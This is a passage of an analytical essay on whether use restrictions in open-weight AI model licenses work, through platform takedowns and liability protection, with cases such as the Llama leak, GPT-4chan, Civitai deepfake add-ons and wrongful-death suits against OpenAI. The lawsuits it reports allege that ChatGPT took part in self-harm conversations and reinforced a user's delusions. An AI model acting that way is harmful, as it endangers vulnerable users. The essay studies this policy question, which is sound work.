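The researchers also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, where licenses with use restrictions covered 12.1% of the licensed models, about half the share that RAILs alone had in January 2024. The wording of the restrictions overlapped considerably across licenses, which the researchers interpret as a sign that developers are converging on a common set of clauses. Shared wording could also mean that developers copied each other's licenses without thinking much about the content.

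All of these measurements concern what developers wrote. The researchers say that tools for tracking whether users comply are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a product contains licensed code, but is less able to detect what the product is for. They suggest adding traceable marks to models and their output, and creating a public place to report violations. A mark could show that Llama wrote a product review, but someone would still have to find out whether the reviewer had bought the product.

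To test whether restrictions influence users, researchers would need to compare users of a restricted model with similar users of an unrestricted one. DeepSeek's licenses happen to allow something close to this, because the V3 license banned military use and the R1 license did not. Researchers could count how often engineers at defense companies outside China mention each model in published work. The comparison would be rough because the models differ in fame and ability, but it would at least concern users' behavior.

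## The reply that restrictions support takedowns by hosting platforms

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a website. Hugging Face is the main site for AI models, GitHub hosts software of all kinds, and Civitai specializes in models that generate images. Defenders of use restrictions say that a license clause gives these sites a stated ground for a takedown, the removal of a model file from the site. Unlike deterrence, a takedown also affects people who would ignore the license, because they can no longer download the file from the site.

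A takedown can only affect files that someone has shared. Suppose an online merchant trains Llama further on thousands of glowing reviews so that it writes better fake reviews. A hosting platform can remove this version if the merchant uploads it for other merchants to use, but not while it stays on the merchant's laptop.

### Three grounds for removing a model

Hugging Face could remove the merchant's model for breaking the site's own rules. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, traced how such rules developed at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove, at its "sole discretion", content it had concerns about. By mid-2023 it also had a list of restricted content, including deceptive material, malicious code and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. The list applies to every upload, whatever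 the model's license allows.

Meta could also send the site a copyright notice. Under US law, a website that promptly removes material after such a notice avoids liability for its users' infringement. An uploader who thinks the notice is wrong can file a counter-notice, but must give their identity, which makes them easier to sue. Copyright may not cover model weights, but a website usually has little to gain from fighting over a stranger's file, so a notice can get the file removed even if a lawsuit would fail. Sites sometimes resist. In 2020 GitHub removed a program for downloading YouTube videos after a complaint from the recording industry, then restored it, apparently on legal advice.

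The remaining ground for a takedown is a breach of the model's license. Hugging Face's list includes content that violates "an applicable License", and the site can act on a breach without a complaint from the developer. A breach can also support a copyright notice, but Llama's current license lets people share the model, so Meta would have to argue that the merchant lost that permission by breaking the terms.

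Hugging Face already restricts deceptive content, so it could remove the merchant's model even if Meta's policy didn't mention fake reviews. A use restriction gives the site a new reason to act only when the restriction forbids something the site's own rules allow. A restriction may also help the site justify a removal to an angry uploader.

Breaches of a use restriction are often hard for a moderator to judge, unlike a copied photograph, which the moderator can compare with the original. For example, some Responsible AI Licenses forbid realistic depictions of people that aren't labeled as artificial. To apply that clause to an image generator, the moderator has to decide whether pictures that nobody has made yet would count as realistic. Many other clauses concern what people do after downloading a model, which the platform can't see. Gorwa and Veale conclude that if developers leave enforcement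 to the platforms, licenses become a more expensive and less consistent form of content moderation.

### Meta's notices after the first Llama leak

Researchers who applied for the first Llama model in February 2023 had to agree to a noncommercial license. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face after it leaked on BitTorrent, and Meta filed takedown requests.

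GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives. In one dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked it to remove a repository called llama-dl. Meta claimed that it owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in Llama and that nobody could distribute it without written permission. The notice doesn't mention the license or any forbidden use. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories because Meta alleged that most of the users' copies of the repository infringed its rights to the same extent as the original.

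GitHub would therefore have removed the files because of the copyright claim even if Meta had never listed a forbidden use. Meta's position was strong because it hadn't given the public permission to share the model. Later Llama licenses do give that permission, subject to the acceptable use policy, so Meta now has a weaker basis for a takedown notice against someone who only passes on a copy. A developer can get copies taken down more easily if it reserves the right to distribute a model than if it permits distribution and restricts use.

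The notices could not reach BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to each other and no company holds a central copy.

Meta still sends legal notices. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* says that in 2026 Heretic, a small open-source project, removed its altered versions of Llama after receiving one and set up a mirror of its work in Germany. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* adds that Meta's legal claims were not fully public, so it isn't clear whether a use restriction played any part.

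### GPT-4chan

In 2022 the machine learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post on the board more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. A graduate student who tried the demo four times with harmless tweets got a racial slur on one attempt and a conspiracy theory about Jews on another.

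Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first decided to leave the model up. According to the AI Incident Database, he required that the model's page carry clear warnings and that the site switch off the demo. In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, one user proposed checking applicants before giving them access, as providers of some medical datasets do. Kilcher asked critics to name an actual harm that GPT-4chan made possible and GPT-J did not.

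Hugging Face then limited who could download the model, and soon afterward disabled access altogether. A notice on the page said that using the model for hate speech, spam or harassment "is considered a misuse of this model". Hugging Face could already close access under its general right to remove content. The notice, which reads like a use restriction, appeared when the site closed access and explained that decision.

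Hugging Face's staff had considered a license as an alternative to removal. One of them wrote that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure people used GPT-4chan only for research. So the company took the model down partly because it didn't trust a use restriction to work, which is close to the critics' argument.

By then, people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, an online AI magazine. Several offered copies elsewhere and posted links on Twitter, Reddit and other sites.

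### A removal that cited a license clause

In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let users make an imitation of Xi Jinping's voice sing whatever they liked. Its creator had used voice-conversion software whose license prohibited "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face cited that clause. The site later said that the rights holder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the Chinese government had applied pressure.

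The clause may well have made a difference. In 2021 GitHub received a Chinese request to remove similar programs that imitated Xi, on the ground that they broke Chinese law, and it apparently refused to remove them worldwide. However, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that the Hugging Face co-founder who removed one such model also cited the site's own ban on impersonation without consent, which Hugging Face could have enforced without the clause.

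404 Media also found that Hugging Face still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden. If the clause was decisive, it helped remove what looks like political satire about one leader while similar models of another stayed up. The case is evidence that license clauses can support takedowns, but not that the takedowns they support are the right ones.

### Models made to depict real people

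A much larger set of cases involves sexual images of people who never agreed to them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models that Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of which produce realistic pictures of a particular person. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. In a closer analysis of about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

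Most of these models are small add-on files that adjust a general image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, to reproduce one person's appearance. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

The add-on files multiplied even though Stable Diffusion's license bans nonconsensual sexual images. Almost 2,400 new add-ons appeared on Civitai in December 2024. An add-on isn't itself a sexual image, so someone who uploads one can argue that they haven't broken the license.

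Hawkins and colleagues found a similar gap in Civitai's rules. The site banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by showing a modest sample picture. Hugging Face's rules were stricter and prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Yet the researchers found almost 200 models of real people there, and no mention of consent on any of the pages they examined.

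Civitai did better at keeping out models for making sexual images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload such models, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site that were designed to produce realistic pictures of minors. Civitai was enforcing its own rule here too, so this success isn't evidence for license clauses.

Civitai tightened its rules for models of adults under financial pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes an early step, in which the site stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. On May 22, 2025, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even harmless ones, calling this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

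Civitai also pointed to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025). President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act three days before the announcement. *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025) explains that the Act prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires websites to set up a process for removing them on request. The Act covers images, not the models that make them, but Civitai displayed both. Neither the payment companies nor the new law relied on Stable Diffusion's license.

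Among video generators, a license ban doesn't seem to predict which models people use for sexual content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compared ten popular open-weight models, five of which had licenses prohibiting nonconsensual sexual images. Four of the ten had a disproportionately large share of sexual content, and two of those four had such a ban. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the models differ in quality and training data.

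### What happens to removed models

Users were preparing for removals long before Civitai's ban. Gorwa and Veale quote a user who spent an hour in 2023 downloading celebrity models in case the site deleted them. Civitai later offered subscribers private storage that kept a copy of any model the site removed.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face by July 2025. Uploading them took less than three months. The total is about a seventh of the number of celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban may have reduced what people could find on the largest sites.

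Hugging Face already had ample grounds to remove the copies because its rules prohibited them. Some of its executives had also called nonconsensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in a magazine article, as Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, some of the models still stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. Another clause in Stable Diffusion's license would probably not have made the company act faster.

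Other copies went to sites that exist to preserve them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people request and share sexual deepfakes, using posts from late January to early March 2026. A single archive site held 98.7% of the models shared on the board. On that site, 63.0% of the models had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download. The references in *Monet* (2026), a study of image generators built for harmful services, include a list of mirror sites and a published guide to finding models that Civitai has deleted.

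An older case suggests that the problem lasts. In June 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it after a public outcry. Copies reached GitHub by July, and GitHub removed them under its own rules. Gorwa and Veale still found several versions on the site in the fall of 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 by searching for terms often associated with sexual deepfakes. This figure is rough because the terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" and "girl".

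*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. Evidence on individual model files points the same way. It shows that copies usually survive, but not how many people gave up looking for them.

### The difference between release and access

A takedown might still prevent harm by making a model less convenient to get. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model, which means making its weights available, and giving people access to it. Access depends on whether a particular person can use the weights, which takes computing power, technical skill and a model that suits the task, so a public file may be useless to someone who can't install it.

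On this account, a takedown reduces access to a model without undoing its release. Solaiman and colleagues say that withdrawing weights from hosting platforms can limit malicious users' access, although nobody can monitor the copies people already run on their own machines. Someone who wants a removed model loses the search results, the instructions and perhaps a button that starts the model on a rented computer. They have to find a copy elsewhere and decide whether to trust a file from a stranger.

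This extra work can stop people whom no license would persuade, such as a committed fraudster with too few technical skills to get the model running. The takedown reply is therefore stronger than the deterrence reply in one respect, since it doesn't depend on persuading the user. But the website removes the file, and it usually doesn't need the license clause to do so.

Stable Diffusion's history shows that difficulty affects what people use. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second generation of the model. Users could have trained the missing ability back in, but three searches on Civitai suggest that few did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted 128 results for sexual content from the second generation, compared with at least 179,345 for the first. Other differences between the generations may explain part of the gap.

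Many people who avoided the filtered model evidently used an unfiltered one. The same can happen after a takedown if a similar model is still available. *Video Deepfake Abuse* nevertheless rejects the argument that one company's precautions are pointless when others take none. If the easiest tools become harder to find, some people may not bother to look for alternatives.

People who can't make deepfakes themselves can also ask someone who can. The deepfakes on the 4chan board came largely from a small group who filled other people's requests. The most prolific of them made 780 images and videos. Before its ban, Civitai let users offer rewards for custom work. Biometric Update describes a study in which 86% of the deepfake requests on the site involved add-on models. One person who keeps a removed file can therefore supply many people who would never have found it.

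Takedowns are also less effective against some newer video generators, which can animate a single photograph without a special add-on for each victim. In the material Cui and colleagues collected, 55.8% of the deepfakes depicted people who were not celebrities. Removing every celebrity model would do little to protect them if the general-purpose generator stayed online.

### How much a takedown slows a well-resourced actor

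A state agency or a wealthy criminal group can hire people who know how to find and run a model, so losing the instructions and the demo hardly affects it. It needs only one working copy, and its chance of getting one depends largely on how many people downloaded the model before the site removed it.

Suppose each downloader independently has a 1% chance of being willing to pass the file on. The chance that at least one of *n* downloaders will do so is

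$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each downloader independently has a 1% chance of sharing the file, the chance that at least one does passes one half at 69 downloads. At 1,400 downloads, roughly the number GPT-4chan had, the chance that nobody shares it is less than one in a million. The 1% is invented, but even a much lower figure would leave a popular model easy to obtain. A takedown is most likely to keep a file from a well-resourced group if it comes within hours of the upload, before many people have copied the file.

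Running the model used to be harder than finding it. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would cost at least $200,000. A government could easily have paid that, but a fraudster working alone would probably have looked for something cheaper. Muse Spark Open, which Meta introduced in October 2026, has about twice as many parameters and runs on two desktop computers.

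Removing a widely downloaded model therefore probably delays a group with money and staff by hours or days, while someone finds a copy and checks that nobody has tampered with it. An intelligence agency that routinely saves new models may not be delayed at all.

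## The reply that restrictions protect developers from liability

A person hurt by someone else's use of a model may sue the developer, who is usually richer and easier to find than the user. Defenders of use restrictions say the terms help the developer in that lawsuit. This reply doesn't depend on restrictions preventing any harm, because terms that a fraudster ignores may still help a developer such as Meta defend itself in court.

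Three kinds of license term could help protect a developer from liability. A use restriction may support a misuse defense, the argument that the user's forbidden conduct caused the harm and the developer should not have to pay for it. In an indemnity, the user promises to repay the developer's losses if someone else sues the developer. A disclaimer limits what the user can claim from the developer. Only the misuse defense requires a list of forbidden uses. The MIT and Apache licenses restrict no uses, yet both disclaim warranties and limit liability, so a developer can have those protections without an acceptable use policy.

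### What Llama users promise Meta

Under its Llama licenses, Meta provides the model "as is" and excludes liability for lost profits and for indirect or punitive damages. Users agree to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to their use or distribution of the model.

The acceptable use policy adds to this by describing misuse as something the user does because, as Klyman points out, it governs users and not the model. If Llama writes malicious code on request, the user has broken Meta's policy, but the policy does not require Meta to make the model refuse.

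Suppose an online merchant uses Llama to write hundreds of reviews claiming that a competitor's kettles catch fire. The competitor loses sales and sues both the merchant and Meta. Meta spends $300,000 on lawyers and pays $700,000 to settle. Under the indemnity, the merchant owes Meta $1 million.

What Meta can expect to recover is roughly

$$q \times \min(L, W)$$

where *L* is Meta's loss, *W* is what the merchant can pay, and *q* is the chance that Meta can identify the merchant, prove that they accepted the license and win. If the merchant has $50,000 and *q* is one in four, the indemnity is worth $12,500, before the cost of another lawsuit. Against an anonymous fraudster, *q* is close to zero.

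The same promise is worth much more from a hospital chain or a bank, which has assets and probably insurance. The promise also covers claims from permitted uses, so if a hospital follows every rule in Meta's policy and a patient sues over bad advice from its Llama chatbot, the hospital may still have to repay Meta's costs. Courts often read such promises narrowly when the company asking for repayment was itself at fault, but a careful hospital would take the risk seriously.

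Similar terms are nearly universal. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 widely available AI tools and found that all had terms and conditions, virtually all of which included an indemnity. They discuss indemnities mainly in connection with copyright, where a user might unknowingly generate something too close to a protected work and then owe the provider compensation. They compare users to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the damage in a crash.

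A large majority of the terms also ruled out negligence claims against the provider and tightly limited damages. The providers' lawyers evidently think these clauses are worth having, though including them takes little effort.

### People who never agreed

The competitor who sells kettles never accepted Meta's license, so the license's disclaimer and limit on damages give Meta no defense against the competitor's claim. The merchant's promise to indemnify Meta doesn't reduce what the competitor can win and only lets Meta seek reimbursement from the merchant.

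The victims of serious misuse have nearly always signed nothing with the model's developer. This is true of people who receive phishing emails the model wrote, and it would be true of the victims of a biological attack. The disclaimer mostly protects the developer from its own users, such as a company whose product fails because Llama gave wrong answers.

The legal protection that restrictions give developers has limits. California law, which governs Meta's Llama licenses, doesn't let a contract excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. Courts there have also long refused to let manufacturers disclaim strict liability, which makes them responsible when a defective product injures a consumer, even if they weren't careless.

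A clause can still discourage people from suing even if no court would uphold it. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that void terms have this effect, and they suggest penalizing companies that use too many one-sided terms. But the effect depends on people believing they agreed to the terms, and a third party's lawyer will quickly notice that the client never did.

### Foreseeable misuse

The misuse defense matters more, because a developer can also use it against strangers. The developer's lawyers would argue that the merchant deliberately did something harmful and forbidden, and that only the merchant should be blamed.

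US courts generally excuse a maker for a user's misuse only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide whether the misuse was so extraordinary that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury may still assign part of the blame to the user and reduce what the maker pays, but the misuse alone doesn't clear the maker. A deliberate crime doesn't automatically excuse the maker either, and it is no defense if the risk of such a crime is what made the maker's conduct careless.

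A furniture company can expect people to stand on its chairs. A label telling them not to may help the company show that it warned its customers. But the label is also evidence that the company knew people would stand on the chairs, so if a stronger seat would have cost a dollar more, a jury may ask why the company relied on a label instead.

A list of forbidden uses can work against an AI developer in the same way. Meta's Llama policy bans fraud and malicious code, and the Llama 4 version also bans removing the model's safety measures. Meta would struggle to convince a jury that it had not foreseen these acts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, likewise forbid promoting self-harm and developing conventional, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

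Developers would not be safer without the lists, because their own safety tests, published research and years of news reports already show that they know about these risks. The list gives plaintiffs convenient additional evidence of that knowledge, but it may also help show that the developer gave a clear warning. However, courts often hold that a warning is no substitute for a safer design when one was reasonably available.

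How far product law applies to AI models is still unsettled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes cases in which courts asked whether a particular feature worked like part of an ordinary product, rather than whether software in general is a product. This lets plaintiffs argue about warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. Even a company that wins may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments, and a clause in its terms of service is unlikely to prevent that.

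### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known attempt to use such terms as a defense involves a hosted chatbot and a vulnerable teenager, not downloaded model weights or a user who wanted to hurt other people.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, the parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In their complaint, quoted by the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, they called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

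In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It added that if the death had any "cause", Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had contributed to it, according to *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth.

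The terms were only part of OpenAI's defense. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

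The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected to the argument that Adam had broken the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

Edelson's objection identifies a weakness in this use of the terms. A rule against discussing self-harm is more persuasive if the product consistently declines to discuss it in harmful ways. If a jury decided that ChatGPT had taken part in the forbidden conversations, it might see the rule as proof that OpenAI knew the danger. OpenAI would also have trouble calling a use unforeseeable when its own terms mentioned it. OpenAI's evidence that the chatbot repeatedly recommended help is a stronger answer because it concerns what the product did.

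Adam's age might also make the terms less binding on him than on an adult. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can do so.

No judge or jury had publicly resolved these questions by October 2026, and no settlement or trial had been reported in the Raines' case. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, joined the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused all 12 cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a new judge took over.

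By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the group of ChatGPT product liability cases in San Francisco. *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reports that he approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a steering committee of six. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits, filed on October 14, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the group.

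### Two estates and one chatbot

One of the coordinated cases is closer to misuse that injures a stranger. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The suits that followed allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* says that he believed his mother was spying on him.

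The estates of Soelberg and his mother both sued OpenAI. Soelberg had used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can at least argue that its terms limit what his estate may claim. It can't make that argument against his mother's estate unless she had also accepted the terms, and even then her agreement would have concerned her own use.

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did not think its overlap with the state case justified stopping it. He did not rule on misuse or on OpenAI's terms.

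When a third party sues, OpenAI has other defenses. Responding to a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company whose terms permitted every use could make both arguments.

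A hosted model's developer may also weaken its own legal position by enforcing its policy badly. A woman who says a ChatGPT user stalked her alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. She also alleges that OpenAI did nothing when she reported abuse (Poritz, 2026, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). If these allegations are true, she can argue that the company had been warned about this specific user.

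State governments are not parties to user agreements. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safer than they were. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints describe some of OpenAI's guardrails as easy to get around. The complaints also treat measures such as the app's age rating as part of a façade of safety. An attorney general could make the same accusation about an acceptable use policy that a company advertised but never enforced.

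### Suits over downloaded models

No court appears to have decided whether the developer of an open-weight model must pay for a stranger's misuse of a downloaded copy. When San Francisco's city attorney sued over websites that made sexual images with altered open models, the defendants were the companies running the websites.

Such a lawsuit would be harder to win than one over ChatGPT, for reasons that have little to do with the license. The injured person would first have to find out which model the user ran, without the kind of chat records OpenAI keeps, because the model ran on the fraudster's own laptop. They would then have to show that the model made a difference. If three other free models would have written the same phishing email, the developer can argue that the victim would have lost the money anyway.

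Someone who runs downloaded weights has no account with the developer, so a plaintiff also can't claim that the developer ignored warnings about one. The plaintiff would have to challenge the decision to publish the weights, perhaps by showing that the developer's own tests had found a dangerous ability or that the developer could have filtered certain material out of the training data. The developer might reply that someone altered the model after release. That defense would again depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the alteration, and a license clause that forbids removing safeguards suggests that it could.

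The license would play a small part in deciding whether a developer is liable. A jury might see it as one sign of reasonable care, along with safety testing and advice to people building on the model. It seems unlikely to find that a developer took reasonable care if all it did was write a list of rules.

### What regulators make of the clauses

Regulators have mostly treated acceptable use policies as information that companies should disclose. Klyman notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose the policies that apply to a model to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on it. The voluntary commitments that the US government obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 included a similar promise to report appropriate and inappropriate uses. Neither requires a company to enforce its policy. China's February 2024 guidance is more demanding and lists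 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power.

The EU rule has an exception that partly reverses its effect on open models. A provider doesn't have to prepare this documentation if it publishes the weights and certain technical information under a free and open-source license, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A provider can therefore lose the exception by adding restrictions that stop its license from counting as free and open-source.

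Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license limited to research or noncommercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Llama's does. The guidelines allow some proportionate terms aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. A short clause banning weapons development might be allowed, but a list of prohibited uses as long as Meta's is more doubtful.

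Under the guidelines, one unusual restriction does shift responsibility, but only because the regulator decided that it should. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a system it sells there, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

A new European product liability directive will make civil liability stricter for software, including AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce that liability either, although the injured person's own fault may. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A volunteer may benefit from that exemption, but a company that releases a model to attract business will find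 it harder to rely on.

US law is more scattered. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish the models' intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This resembles the EU's disclosure rule. Another California law, which took effect at the same time, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault, so they can still argue that a user misused the system.

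Texas protects developers more directly. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, bans AI for several harmful purposes and gives a company a defense if another person used its system in a way the Act forbids. The defense applies only to state enforcement of that Act, and the company doesn't need a license term to claim it.

### Affordable release and careful release

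Supporters of liability protection for open developers have a reasonable economic argument. A university laboratory that publishes a model for free earns nothing from the people who use it well. If it had to pay for the harm done by people who misuse it, it would probably stop publishing. The "as is" clause in ordinary open-source licenses has for decades let volunteers share code without risking their savings, and many would not have shared it otherwise.

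A contract can also shift liability to whoever is best able to prevent the harm. A hospital that adapts Llama into a chatbot for its patients knows who those patients are, can test the chatbot on medical questions and can have a nurse oversee it. Meta can't do any of this from a distance. An indemnity gives the hospital a financial reason to be careful, and the hospital can decline the deal if the risk seems too high.

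Critics reply that a developer that doesn't pay for harm has less reason to prevent it. Only the developer can decide how to filter the training data, how thoroughly to test the model and whether to publish the weights. Promising to repay the developer won't make a fraudster more careful.

The disagreement is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the probability of some harm by *d*. If the damage would be *D*, the precaution is worthwhile for society when *c* < *dD*. A developer that cares only about money will compare *c* with

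$$s \times d \times \min(D, A)$$

where *A* is what the developer could pay before going bankrupt and *s* is the share of the damage it expects to bear after the license terms and other defenses have done their work.

When a potential harm is around $100 million, legal protection can lead a developer to take less care. A $3 million precaution that makes such a harm five percentage points less likely saves about $5 million on average, so a developer that expects to bear the full loss will take it. If its lawyers believe that the license and other defenses will halve what it pays, the expected saving drops to about $2.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs, and the developer will not take it.

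The terms probably shift much less than half of the loss when the injured person is a stranger. But *s* is what the developer expects to pay, and an executive who overestimates the license's protection may skip a precaution that a better-informed one would take. The formula also leaves out reputation, employees' consciences and fear of regulation, which encourage precaution.

Lawmakers could compromise by letting businesses allocate losses among themselves by contract while keeping the developer liable to injured third parties for carelessness in training, testing or release. Small laboratories would need affordable insurance, or an exemption for models that pose little danger. Ordinary negligence law already comes close to this compromise, because it requires only reasonable care and doesn't make a developer pay for every crime committed with its model.

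### Damage beyond what a developer can pay

In a catastrophe, the developer's ability to pay matters more than the license. Suppose filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of a catastrophe causing $1 trillion in damage by one in 10,000. On average, the filtering would save society $100 million, five times its cost.

A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that in a lawsuit, so taking the precaution saves it only $5 million on average, even if no license term protects it. That is less than the precaution costs, so a purely selfish developer would skip it. A license that halved the developer's share would lower the saving to $2.5 million, but the developer would skip the precaution even without the license.

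Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it applies even to the largest companies. Booth reported that OpenAI was worth $500 billion in November 2025. If an attack killed a million people and courts awarded $1 million for each death, the damages would be $1 trillion, twice that amount, before counting the injured or the cost to the economy. At $10 million per death, the total would be $10 trillion. OpenAI also couldn't turn its whole value into cash, since much of it depends on future business that such a disaster would put in doubt.

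An indemnity adds almost no protection here. The attacker might be dead, in prison or out of reach abroad, and no private person could repay a trillion dollars. Insurers are unlikely to cover an unlimited loss either. US nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund after a major accident, and it caps their total liability. That arrangement makes money available to victims, whereas a model license clause can only shift liability from the developer to a user who can't pay.

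## Which of these functions reduces catastrophic risk

If 1,000 online merchants would each generate and post 50 fake reviews, a use restriction that dissuades one in ten of them reduces the total from 50,000 to 45,000. The harm from fake reviews, spam and petty fraud falls roughly in proportion to the number of people a restriction deters, so a restriction that deters only some of them is still worth having.

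Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and it doesn't fall in proportion to the number of people a restriction deters. One person who releases an engineered virus may kill as many people as ten would. The risk therefore depends on the chance that anybody goes ahead, and that depends mostly on the people who are hardest to deter.

### The chance of at least one attempt

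Suppose *n* people could use a downloaded model to attempt a mass-casualty attack, and person *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of trying in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Each factor is the chance that one person does not try, and their product is the chance that nobody does. Compliant users have zero probability of trying, so their number does not affect the product.

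In an invented example, ten committed actors each have a 1% chance of trying, and persuadable users each have a 0.001% chance. A license clause deters 30% of the persuadable users and none of the committed actors.

| Persuadable users | Chance of an attempt without the clause | Chance with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 55% |

With 1,000 persuadable users, nearly all the risk comes from the ten committed actors, and the clause hardly changes the total. With 100,000, the persuadable users would together make one attempt a year on average, ten times as many as the committed actors. The clause then cuts the total risk by about 12 percentage points, to a still appalling 55%.

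The critics' argument therefore holds only if persuadable people contribute little to the risk of catastrophe, or if a clause would deter very few of them. These are factual claims that the mathematics doesn't prove.

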